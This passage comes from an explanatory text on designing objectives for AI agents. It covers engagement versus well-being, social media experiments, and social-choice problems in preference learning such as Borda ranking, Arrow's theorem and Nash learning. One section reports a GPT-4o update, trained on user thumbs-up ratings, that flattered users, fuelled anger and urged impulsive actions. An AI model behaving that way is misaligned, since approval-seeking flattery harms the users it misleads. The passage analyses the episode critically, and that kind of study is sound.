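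A platform can also interrupt people. A suggested break gives the reflective system a chance to act, so if many viewers leave as soon as one appears, they probably already wanted to stop. Autoplay reduces that chance, so if switching it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences depend on the designer correctly understanding how breaks and autoplay affect people, which Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge the data alone can't establish.

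### What Twitter's users wanted to see

Milli and colleagues checked engagement against stated preferences in February 2023. For each of 806 Twitter users, they collected the first ten tweets the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to be shown tweets like each one. Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. If time spent reflected what people wanted, participants should have preferred the ranking's choices.

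Engagement was a weak guide to what readers wanted. Overall, they preferred the tweets selected by the engagement-based ranking to those in the chronological feed by only 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked the political tweets it selected less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Those political tweets also expressed far more anger (0.75 standard deviations), and the ranking's choices left readers feeling worse about their political opponents (0.17 standard deviations).

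The researchers then built a third feed from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of about twenty collected. It contained less anger and less partisan hostility than the engagement feed. But most of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. This shows that people's stated preferences can have faults too, though the experiment can't show what a platform could achieve with its full supply of tweets, because there were so few to choose from and half had been picked for engagement. Northwestern University (2026) reports a different remedy, a feed that gave less prominence to the most prolific posters and to toxic posts. It reduced exposure to toxic content, and people enjoyed the platform as much as before.

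Some kinds of engagement are better evidence than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated values of 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) with the values expressed in their feeds in 2024. Users' stated values tended to match those in posts from accounts they followed, with an average correlation of 0.30. The correlation between users' stated values and the values that the ranking promoted was −0.15.

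| Correlation with the user's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

The ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, although people often reply in order to argue. Epstein and colleagues suggest that users who argue with posts they dislike are therefore shown more of them. They haven't tested this causally, and their engagement data came from only 149 participants. Even so, a designer who has to use engagement should check separately how well each kind reflects users' welfare. For example, adding a film to her list is probably better evidence of what is good for a viewer than failing to stop one that started automatically.

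Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, offers a general reason for such failures. Quick emotional reactions are more frequent and consistent than considered judgements, and so easier to predict. Systems trained to predict behaviour therefore learn mostly from these reactions. The argument is conceptual, and speed can't be the whole explanation, because likes matched people's values better than replies did, even though liking a post takes less time.

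### Experiments on using social media less

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that estimated how much of people's social media use is unwanted. About 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers randomly assigned them to treatment and control groups for two interventions.

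The first offered people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they still used these apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit.

The second let people set daily limits on each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and people usually couldn't override it on the spot. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 89% did, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks, which is hard to explain if their minutes online simply showed what they wanted.

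From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems, made worse by habit, account for 48 minutes a day, or 31% of use. That is close to the unwanted share in the more moreish version of the clip service, 2 clips in 7. The estimate was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 for 13%, so a designer can't correct for overuse by taking a third off everyone's minutes. The participants weren't representative of American adults. The researchers had also guided them through setting limits that matched their ideal use, so simply offering the feature would probably have had a smaller effect.

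*Digital Addiction* (2021), the same researchers' original paper on the experiment, also reports that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems. Some users may therefore resemble the viewer who underestimates p. If so, their coming back doesn't show that the service is good for them.

Using social media less improved measured well-being only slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations in the paid group and 0.04 in the group with limits. The second figure is too small to distinguish from zero. The improvement came mainly from better concentration. Neither intervention had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety, though people reduced their use for at most six weeks, which may be too short to change these outcomes.

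What people do with the time they save also matters. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, people who deactivated Facebook spent most of the freed time on other smartphone apps, and people who deactivated Instagram spent all of it that way. If an assistant stops at eleven, the viewer might likewise switch to her phone. The assistant's designer should measure whether she sleeps more, because a fall in viewing time wouldn't show that.

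A product that people overuse can still be valuable to them. Under simplifying assumptions, Allcott and colleagues estimate that overuse costs $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. Estimates of what a single platform is worth to its American users range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

### When users' ratings misled OpenAI

Chatbot developers also train on approval, and a rating at least requires the user to make a judgement. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT. It had to withdraw the update, partly because the company had relied on such judgements. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

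OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably made the model more sycophantic, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers, as participants in PRISM-X did. But the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI doesn't report a test that isolates the effect of the ratings.

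Approval misled the company again when it tested the update. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. The users seemed to like it, and the standard evaluations looked good too. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no deployment test for sycophancy, and it launched the update based on the users' reactions. By Sunday, April 27, it could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and the next day it began restoring the earlier version.

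The user test was unlikely to catch this fault because it measured approval, which training had made the model better at winning. A designer needs at least one check that uses a different kind of evidence, such as experts reading conversations or users reporting later how advice turned out.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block launches over bad behaviour even when user tests looked good. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised to weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but it may not help someone who stays satisfied for months with an assistant that always agrees with them.

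### Leaving users to steer

If an algorithm learns from what users do, they may be able to train it to serve them better by ignoring what they don't want. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models what this would take. In the model, each user has a reflective system that decides whether to start an item and an impulsive system that determines how long they stay. The algorithm knows users' strategies and recommends whatever will produce the most engagement.

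Suppose the viewer watches four episodes of a thriller on average and two of a documentary, but gets more out of the documentary. If she always accepts documentaries, she has to refuse thrillers more than half the time before documentaries become more engaging recommendations for her. Each time she refuses, she gives up an evening's entertainment that she would have enjoyed somewhat. Other users who prefer thrillers make it harder for the algorithm to infer what she wants.

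Refusing is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. In a simplified example, a thriller is worth 1 to her and a documentary 2, and the algorithm switches from thrillers to documentaries after three refusals. Over six recommendations, refusing the first three gives her 3 × 2 = 6, the same as accepting six thrillers, so she gains only if she plans more than six recommendations ahead. Shirali proves that such a threshold exists in the full model. Users with less foresight end up adapting to the algorithm's objective.

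A small, deliberately useless effort can greatly lower the threshold. Suppose the viewer watches the thriller but can also click a button that does nothing except signal her disinterest. If clicking reduces her utility by 0.5 and is enough to make the algorithm switch to what she prefers, her total after two recommendations is 1 − 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 instead of 2. The signal is credible because people who want more thrillers have no reason to make the effort. Shirali's results are theoretical, and real algorithms may interpret such clicks less accurately, but the results support giving the viewer an easy way to say "not this kind of thing tonight" and giving that feedback more weight than minutes watched.

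### Training for well-being

*Position* argues that companies should do more of this work themselves. It calls on them to offer at least one widely accessible mode, which users would choose to switch on, that optimises for long-term well-being instead of approval of the latest reply. Its concern is advice on relationships, habits and hard decisions, where what people want to hear often differs from what helps them. The proposal has three parts:

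- Training and evaluation would use delayed outcomes, such as whether people regret a decision or make progress towards their goals.
- Users would choose the assistant's role. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with them, and a coach challenges them.
- The assistant would briefly justify any disagreement, and the user could overrule it.

The last two parts answer much of the charge of paternalism, since the user asks for the challenge and can reject it. The first part is much harder to carry out. If someone feels better after two months and 300 conversations, a developer can't easily tell which replies helped, or whether any did. *Position* recognises this as a credit-assignment problem, in which feedback arrives too late and too rarely to show which actions produced the result. Developers then tend to train on whatever signal is plentiful, usually approval.

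General well-being would also be a noisy reward, so outcomes more directly tied to the advice are more promising. For example, if a user sends an angry email, the assistant could ask a week later whether they are glad they sent it. The answer would still be a form of approval, but the user would give it after the consequences had started to appear.

### When engagement is good enough

Engagement data has advantages over these alternatives. It is cheap to collect, reflects how people choose to spend their time, and is far more plentiful than survey data. Even in the Twitter audit, people slightly preferred the tweets ranked by engagement overall.

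Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is nearly as good as maximising utility if no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per item. Suppose that p never exceeds 0.05, every item's value is within 0.02 of 1.5, W is 1, and the best session for the viewer averages 6 items. Her maximum net utility is then about 3, and their formula implies that maximising engagement leaves her at most 0.32 below that. The guarantee weakens quickly as the content becomes more tempting or more uneven in value.

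A designer can check these conditions with a small survey, then use the plentiful engagement data where they hold. When a viewer chooses full-length documentaries herself, with autoplay off, how often she finishes them is probably a good guide to which she would like next, though the same is probably not true of short clips in a feed at midnight. Combining survey and engagement data can also have a commercial benefit. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts on seven major platforms, who agreed that including survey answers in a ranking can make users more likely to stay.

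## Combining the interests of several principals

Suppose the company behind the evening assistant has to choose what happens when an episode ends. The next episode could start automatically (option A), or the assistant could ask first (option B). Sixty percent of users slightly prefer A, valuing it at 0.6 and B at 0.5. The other 40% have early alarms and trouble stopping, and they value A at 0 and B at 1. Average utility is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36 for A and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70 for B. B has the higher average, but a designer who knows only which option each user chose may well pick A, because most users prefer it.

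### When to combine interests at all

If the assistant knows which kind of user it has, it can give A to the majority and B to the early risers, for an average of 0.76. A designer should therefore combine people's interests only when the assistant can't tailor its choice to each kind of user. Two flatmates with one television have to share a choice. A new user has no history, so the assistant needs a default. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) adds cases where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

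In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) build reward models that infer a hidden description of each user and use it to score answers. Such models need enough data on each person, and in PRISM-X the personal component added little to a pooled model.

Modeling groups of users is a compromise between one model for everyone and one for each person. But groups overlap, since the same user may be both a parent and a shift worker. With ten groups, learning separately for every combination could mean 1,024 learning problems. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, avoid this by keeping one lottery (a probability distribution over the possible responses) for each group. When a user compares two responses, the algorithm combines the lotteries of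 that user's groups and uses the answer to update them all.

One test of the algorithm used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The best single lottery for the worst-served group would have given that group 8% more average utility than the algorithm did. When everyone got the same lottery, the shortfall was 28%. The designer has to name the groups in advance, and small groups need a large sample.

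### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

When people must share an outcome, the best-known argument for adding up their utilities is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It has three conditions:

- Each person ranks gambles by expected utility.
- The group's ranking, which the agent acts on, also follows expected utility.
- If everyone prefers one gamble to another, or everyone is indifferent, so is the group. Economists call this the Pareto condition.

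The conclusion is that the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities:

U(x) = w₁ × u₁(x) + w₂ × u₂(x) + ... + wₙ × uₙ(x)

Other rules can make an agent overrule a preference that all its principals share. Suppose the agent scores each outcome by the utility of whoever does worst. The viewer's film gives her 1 and her flatmate 0, his football match gives her 0 and him 1, and a quiz show gives each of them 0.4. The film and the match both score 0, so a coin toss between them also has an expected score of 0, and the agent picks the quiz show. But both flatmates prefer the coin toss, which gives each of them an expected utility of 0.5.

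A learned objective will satisfy the Pareto condition only approximately. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that if the group's utility violates the condition by no more than a given tolerance, it stays within half that tolerance of some weighted sum of the principals' utilities.

However, the theorem does not determine the weights, and under it fairness in itself adds nothing to an option's score. With equal weights, giving the viewer the television every night scores the same as tossing a coin for it, although many people would think the coin toss fairer.

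Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem describe how people choose between gambles and needn't measure how well off they are. Someone who hates risk might turn down a gamble on an extra hour of sleep even though the hour would do them as much good as it would do anyone else. Greaves defends Harsanyi against this objection in *Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*. A designer who has measured well-being in some other way can add up those measurements, but needs a separate argument for adding them.

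### Comparing one person's good with another's

A weighted sum needs everyone's utilities in the same unit, but choices don't determine that unit, because they reveal only the product of b and the gap between two rewards. The early risers would give the same answers if b were 20 and B were worth 1 to them, or if b were 200 and B were worth 0.1. In the second case, A would win with an average of 0.36 to B's 0.34. So a designer who assumes that everyone has the same b is also deciding how to compare people's utilities, perhaps without noticing.

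Another common approach rescales utilities so that everyone's worst option is 0 and best is 1. That makes the majority's mild preference count as much as the early risers' strong one, and A wins by 0.6 to 0.4.

Many modern economists reject such comparisons between people altogether, according to Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*. Ng defends them, partly by drawing on the economist Francis Edgeworth's proposal to measure happiness in units of the smallest increase a person can notice. No streaming service will measure happiness this way, but rougher evidence may be enough. If B makes the majority press a button once and A makes the early risers lose an hour's sleep, few people would say that the two burdens are equal.

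Some rules require even more information. Adding 1 to both of the early risers' utilities makes A worth 1 to them and B worth 2. Their choices stay the same, because only gaps affect choices, and B still has the higher average. But a rule that maximises the lowest utility switches from B to A, because the lowest utility is now 0.6 under A and 0.5 under B. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, weighted sums are the only way of combining rewards that gives the same ranking for every set of rewards consistent with the choices. To use a rule that maximises the lowest utility, or one that multiplies utilities together, the designer therefore needs other evidence of how well off each person is.

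### What rankings alone can't settle

A designer might hope to avoid comparing people by using only each person's ranking of the options. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows what this costs. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also satisfying these conditions:

- If everyone ranks x above y, so does the group.
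- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Majority voting fails because it can produce circular preferences, as the Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century. Suppose one flatmate ranks film over series over documentary, another ranks series over documentary over film, and a third ranks documentary over film over series. By two votes to one, the group prefers the film to the series, the series to the documentary, and the documentary to the film. No reward function can represent these preferences, because the film's reward would have to be higher than itself.

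Arrow's theorem rules out any objective that is built from rankings alone and meets all of the theorem's conditions. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proof that this impossibility comes from treating utilities as rankings that can't be compared between people. If some comparison is possible, a designer can use the average utility.

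### What one fitted reward hides

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), many designers pool everyone's comparisons, fit one Bradley-Terry model and train the agent to maximise the resulting reward, without choosing a rule for combining people's preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the fitted reward ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of comparisons it wins against the others.

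The reason is visible in how the fit works:

1. The fitting procedure adjusts the rewards until each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.
2. In the model, an option with a higher reward wins more often.
3. So the option with the higher fitted reward is the one that won more often in the data.

This assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the model can assign any reward to each option. The autoplay example has only two options, so the Borda winner is whichever wins more than half the comparisons.

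| | b = 5 | b = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority's chance of choosing A | 62% | 88% |
| Early risers' chance of choosing A | under 1% | almost 0% |
| A's share of all comparisons | 38% | 53% |
| Option with the higher fitted reward | B | A |
| Average utility of that option | 0.70 | 0.36 |

The result gets worse as b rises and people's choices become more reliable, with the switch at about b = 16. At b = 5, the majority often chooses B, which shows that its preference is weak. At b = 20, that weak preference looks almost as strong as the early risers' large one, because an early riser can't do more than choose B every time.

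This can't be detected from the pooled data, because A would also win 53% of comparisons at b = 20 if every user preferred it by 0.006. No method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for people who never make mistakes, and Shirali and colleagues prove it for a wide class of choice models. The fitted ranking matches the ranking by average utility in some cases, for instance when differences between people act like random noise that is equally large for every option.

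Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot leave it out, which spares the majority a moment's reading, but poorer students may miss information they need to afford college. Making the sample match the user population wouldn't solve this if most users really are rich.

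Borda ranking can also favour an option that nobody much likes. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third have the opposite tastes, and the rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of their comparisons against each alternative, so they rank first.

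The ranking even depends on which other options the designer included. In another example from the same paper, raising one response's share of the comparison data from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two, however much data there is. The same sensitivity appeared in data from a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle. Borda ranked "not too likely" first, although Republicans, Democrats and the remaining respondents each ranked it second or third. The average reward favoured "not at all likely". A modest change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner. The rewards in this test were estimated using an assumed choice model.

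### Recovering the strength of preferences

If the designer can't tell from anonymous choices how much people care, they can record other data. Shirali and colleagues show that even linking each comparison to one other by the same user helps, because it reveals how much users differ. They use this information to approximately correct the training.

Echenique and colleagues use the time people take to answer. They assume that someone comparing two options gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold in favour of one. A larger difference in utility makes the evidence accumulate faster, so the person answers sooner. Without the response times, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry. With them, the average utility difference can be estimated even if each person is anonymous and answers only once. The early risers would choose B quickly, and the majority would take longer to choose A.

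On an existing dataset of choices between earlier and later rewards, their method did about as well as one given the threshold in advance, while estimates from choices alone stayed biased. But the method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, which is again a way of comparing people. Under this assumption, someone who answers quickly out of carelessness would appear to care a great deal. The basic model also leaves out the time it takes to read two long chatbot answers.

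A designer who can't collect more data can still look for disagreement among raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. They tested the models on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without labels showing which was which. The answers' visible features explained 53% of the variation in scores in the mixed data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. The researchers then ranked answers by the bottom of the range, which penalises answers that some raters would strongly reject. The share of manipulative prompts for which the reward model preferred the harmful answer fell from 25% with standard training to 13%, while its accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

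### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility a method achieves. In the autoplay example, this ratio is 0.70 / 0.36 = 1.9 when the fitted reward picks A. A method's distortion is the largest such ratio over all possible populations. They assume that every utility is between 0 and 1 and that each person follows the Boltzmann rule with the same b.

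If each user answers only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

(b / 2) × (1 + exp(−b)) / (1 − exp(−b))

however many users there are. For large b this is about half of b. The proof uses a population that can be illustrated with b = 20. Suppose 9% of users value one film at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 91% value that film at 0 and everything else at 0.01. The small group's strong preference and the large group's faint one balance, so every pair of films splits the votes almost exactly in half. The special film has about ten times the average utility of any other, but nothing in the comparisons identifies it.

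Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It sets up a game in which two players each choose a lottery over responses, and each tries to produce the response that more people prefer. The solution is a lottery that no other lottery beats on average. For the three flatmates whose preferences form a cycle, this lottery gives each programme a one-in-three chance.

| b | Distortion guaranteed by Nash learning | Upper bound for standard RLHF |
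|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 |

At b = 5, Nash learning is therefore guaranteed to achieve at least 39% of the best average utility, and standard training at least 16%. The figure for standard training comes from an upper bound on the worst-case ratio of the best average utility to the average utility achieved. The true worst-case ratio may be lower, but for large b it is at least about b, roughly twice that of Nash learning.

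The table assumes that the agent may learn any behaviour. In practice, developers also penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour, and this can make standard training much worse. Suppose nearly all comparisons are between one of two answers, x or y, and a popular answer z, which the original model almost never gives. The reward model then learns very little about how x and y compare with each other. A tiny minority that loves y can push it ahead of x, even if x is much better for people on average. The penalty keeps the agent from giving z more than rarely, so it gives y. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion in such cases can grow exponentially with b, and that it has no limit under some ways of choosing the pairs. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, because the lotteries it has to beat are under the same constraint.

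These guarantees are for the worst case, so a method with a better one doesn't always give a better result. With two options, Nash learning puts all the probability on the one that wins more comparisons, and in the autoplay example at b = 20 it also picks A.

### Sharing outcomes in proportion

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to this winner-takes-all result. If slightly more than half of a population prefers one answer, both methods always give that answer, and a tiny shift in opinion reverses the outcome completely. They propose population-proportional alignment, which requires the probability of giving each answer to be at least a fixed fraction of the share of people who like it best.

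The simplest rule of this kind is random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives everyone that person's favourite. Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to carry it out, because populations with different favourites can produce the same comparisons. But they do limit how many people can favour each option. If 45% of people prefer the film to the series, at most 45% can like the film best. The algorithm of Kim and colleagues finds which population shares are consistent with all the comparisons and chooses a lottery close to them. It also has a setting that gradually moves the result towards an option that beats every other by majority, if there is one.

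Proportional shares keep minorities from being shut out, but they don't reflect how much people care or what they would accept as a second choice. With 60% of users favouring A, random dictatorship would give A on 60% of evenings and B on the rest. The average utility would be 0.6 × 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.50, compared with 0.36 for always choosing A and 0.70 for always choosing B. Random dictatorship is better suited to choices that people make repeatedly, such as which flatmate's film to watch, than to choices that must be consistent, such as whether to give dangerous medical advice.

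### When the reward overrules everyone

A fitted reward can rank one option above another even when every person prefers the other. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proved that this can happen when the reward is a weighted sum of an option's features. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain why with an example that needs only one rater. The version below adds numbers and feature names to their example.

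Suppose a rater values accuracy at 1 per unit and length at 0.1. Answer x is one unit longer than answer y and equally accurate. Answer z is 0.01 units shorter than y and 0.01 more accurate. If y is worth 0, then x is worth 0.1 and z is worth 0.009, so the rater prefers z to y. Now suppose we fit a reward model to the rater's comparisons of these answers, and the squares of its two weights must add up to 1. Two of the three comparisons involve the large difference in length, so the best fit puts almost all the weight on length and ranks z below y. Disagreement between raters has a similar effect to this limit on the weights, because strong rewards in either direction would contradict some of the raters.

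Even with more flexible models, the reward can contradict unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy show that this can happen with polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width. They also show that, under further assumptions, weighted-sum rewards agree with unanimous preferences when the differences between the compared options are spread equally across all directions and are all the same size. Even then, the reward can contradict a consistent majority ranking.

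Real comparisons won't be spread that evenly, but the result is a reason to control which pairs designers collect, or to reweight the pairs during training. Hollender and Kraiczy credit Procaccia and colleagues with a related 2025 result that a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss stops near-copies of an option from changing the ranking. These guarantees matter most when the "voters" are a few principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, because thousands of people rarely agree unanimously.

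A richer description of the options can also expose conflicts that a simpler one hid. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) considers three responses where people prefer the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, each by two to one. A model that can't distinguish the first response from the third has to give them the same reward, so it predicts an even split between them, although people favour the third. A model that can distinguish all three would need a reward gap of ln 2 = 0.69 for each preference. Those gaps add up to 2.08, but under any reward function they must add up to zero, so no reward function can match all three preferences.

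Dong and colleagues split a reward model's avoidable error into the part caused by treating different responses as the same and the part caused by conflicts between people's preferences. Describing responses in more detail reduces the first part but tends to increase the second. In tests on ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, a medium level of detail often gave the lowest total error. A richer model could in principle ignore the extra detail and fit at least as well, so this result is no reason to keep models crude. But it does mean that a designer shouldn't take a crude model's good fit as evidence that people agree.

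### People who answer strategically

People who know how the system combines their answers may have a reason to lie. Suppose five users rank three programmes, and the service gives 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second. Three rank film, series, documentary, and two rank series, film, documentary. The film wins 8 points to 7. If the two series fans falsely put the documentary second, the film falls to 6 and the series wins. Standard preference training also ranks options by this method, called Borda count, so Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it gives raters the same incentive.

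The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that the problem is general. As Benthall and Shekman state it, at least one of three things is true of any system that picks one winner from people's rankings: one voter decides everything, only two outcomes are possible, or someone can gain by voting insincerely. A designer who has users rank three or more settings and picks one for everybody by a fixed rule therefore can't guarantee that ranking honestly is always in each user's interest, unless one user decides everything.

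Choosing the option that is best for whoever is worst off doesn't remove the incentive to misreport preferences either, as *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows with an example of two raters. Both value option A at 0.5. The first values option B at 0.75 and the second values it at 0.375, so the rule picks A. If the first rater pretends that A is worth nothing, the rule picks B, and that rater gets 0.75 instead of 0.5.

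Under random dictatorship, nobody gains by lying, because a person's answer matters only if they are the one drawn at random. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats it as the main example of a rule with this property. Kim and colleagues aim only to limit the effect of lying, so that the probability of selection a group can secure for its favourite option by lying depends on the group's size.

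Benthall and Shekman suggest assessing people's interests separately from combining them, and so not letting a deployed system keep learning from what its principals do. They also mention approval voting, in which people say yes or no to each option, as less open to manipulation than ranking. How much protection against manipulation a system needs depends on who is answering. One rater among a million has little to gain from lying, but a flatmate helping to choose tonight's film can benefit from it, and so can a studio able to organise thousands of accounts.

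### Choosing a rule

The rules differ most in what the designer must know to use them. The table applies them to the autoplay example with b = 20, assuming that the designer has the information each rule needs.

| Rule | What the designer must know | Result and average utility | Who is likely to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fitted reward, or Nash learning | Pooled comparisons | A, 0.36 | Minorities with strong preferences |
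| Equally weighted sum | Everyone's utilities in the same unit | B, 0.70 | People whose loss is smaller than others' gains |
| Maximin: raise the lowest utility | How well off each person is, on a common scale | B, 0.70 | Everyone else, if one person is very hard to please |
| Proportional lottery | Each person's favourite | A 60% of the time, 0.50 | People with an acceptable second choice that is nobody's favourite |
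| Partial order | Each person's own ranking | No answer | Whoever does badly under the existing default |
| Per-person models | Who is using the agent, and enough data on them | A or B by user, 0.76 | People with little data or unusual tastes |

The maximin result changes if the assistant may use a lottery. Choosing A on 45% of evenings gives both groups a utility of 0.545, which raises the lowest utility from 0.5 but lowers the average from 0.70. A designer who prefers maximin should check how much everyone else loses when the lowest utility rises.

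A partial order ranks one option above another only when the grounds are strong enough, and leaves other pairs unranked. The strictest version requires everyone to agree. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) applies this version to training by treating the preferences of different groups as separate objectives and looking for policies that can't be improved for one group without making another worse off. Benthall and Shekman favour allowing partial orders because requiring a complete ranking produces several of the impossibility results. The agent still has to do something when an episode ends, so a partial order needs a fallback, such as asking the people affected.

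Another approach comes from the law, which imposes a duty of impartiality on fiduciaries with several beneficiaries, such as trustees and company directors. Benthall and Shekman explain that these fiduciaries must balance people's interests in light of the purpose of the relationship, without self-interest or favouritism, but needn't treat everyone equally. The company could defend choosing B on the grounds that the assistant exists to give people good evenings, but not choosing A on the grounds that longer viewing sells more advertising. Two honest designers who followed this duty could still choose different weights.

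Benthall and Shekman cite Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks and argues that a designer who chooses such a rule inevitably makes a moral decision. A designer who uses standard software still makes that decision, because different training losses correspond to different voting rules, as *Differential Voting* (2026) points out. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) observe that machine-learning systems often apply such rules without anyone examining them on moral grounds. In the autoplay example, a developer who accepts the default loss has decided that a mild preference and a desperate one can count almost the same.

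Designers who disagree about the weights may still agree about the decision. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend Harsanyi's result to groups that use a set of weightings instead of one. A cautious designer can apply the idea by ranking one option above another only if it scores higher under every weighting that someone could reasonably defend. If the majority as a whole gets weight w and the early risers get 1 − w, B is ahead of A by (1 − w) − 0.1 × w, which is positive for any w below 0.91. The majority makes up only 60% of users, so anyone who prefers A has to justify counting each majority member more than six times as much as each early riser.

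## Writing the result as an objective the agent can optimise

The designer now has an estimate of what is good for the viewer and, if other people share the assistant, a rule for combining their interests. The designer must turn these into an objective that can score every action the agent considers. An agent that searches hard for high scores will also find actions whose estimated value is too high, so the objective should limit how much those errors can harm the viewer.

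### Five forms of objective

| Form | Example for the viewer | What speaks for it | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| One learned reward | A neural network scores each possible evening | It weighs everything together, and standard training methods accept it | It hides the trade-offs and the designer's doubts |
| Reward with hard constraints | Maximise enjoyment, but start nothing that ends after eleven | No amount of enjoyment can buy an exception | Exceptions she would have wanted |
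| Ranked objectives | Protect sleep first, then use enjoyment to break ties | The designer needs an order, not exact weights | Sensible trades between the two |
| Written principles applied by a model | A language model checks each suggestion against a list | She can read the list and change it | Whatever the list omits or the model misjudges |
| A distribution over rewards | A 70% chance that she has finished with a series, 30% that she hasn't | The agent can tell when a question is worth asking | Simplicity, and any safety if the true reward isn't included |

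*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives the conditions under which a designer's preferences can be expressed as maximising a single summed reward. A strict ranking, such as one that puts sleep above enjoyment, generally can't be expressed this way, because whatever finite weight sleep gets, enough enjoyment would outweigh a minute of it. Strict rankings are also too rigid for most purposes. An assistant that always put sleep first would turn down a wonderful film to gain its principal one more minute of sleep. The designer can soften the ranking with a threshold, so that sleep comes first only until she has had seven and a half hours.

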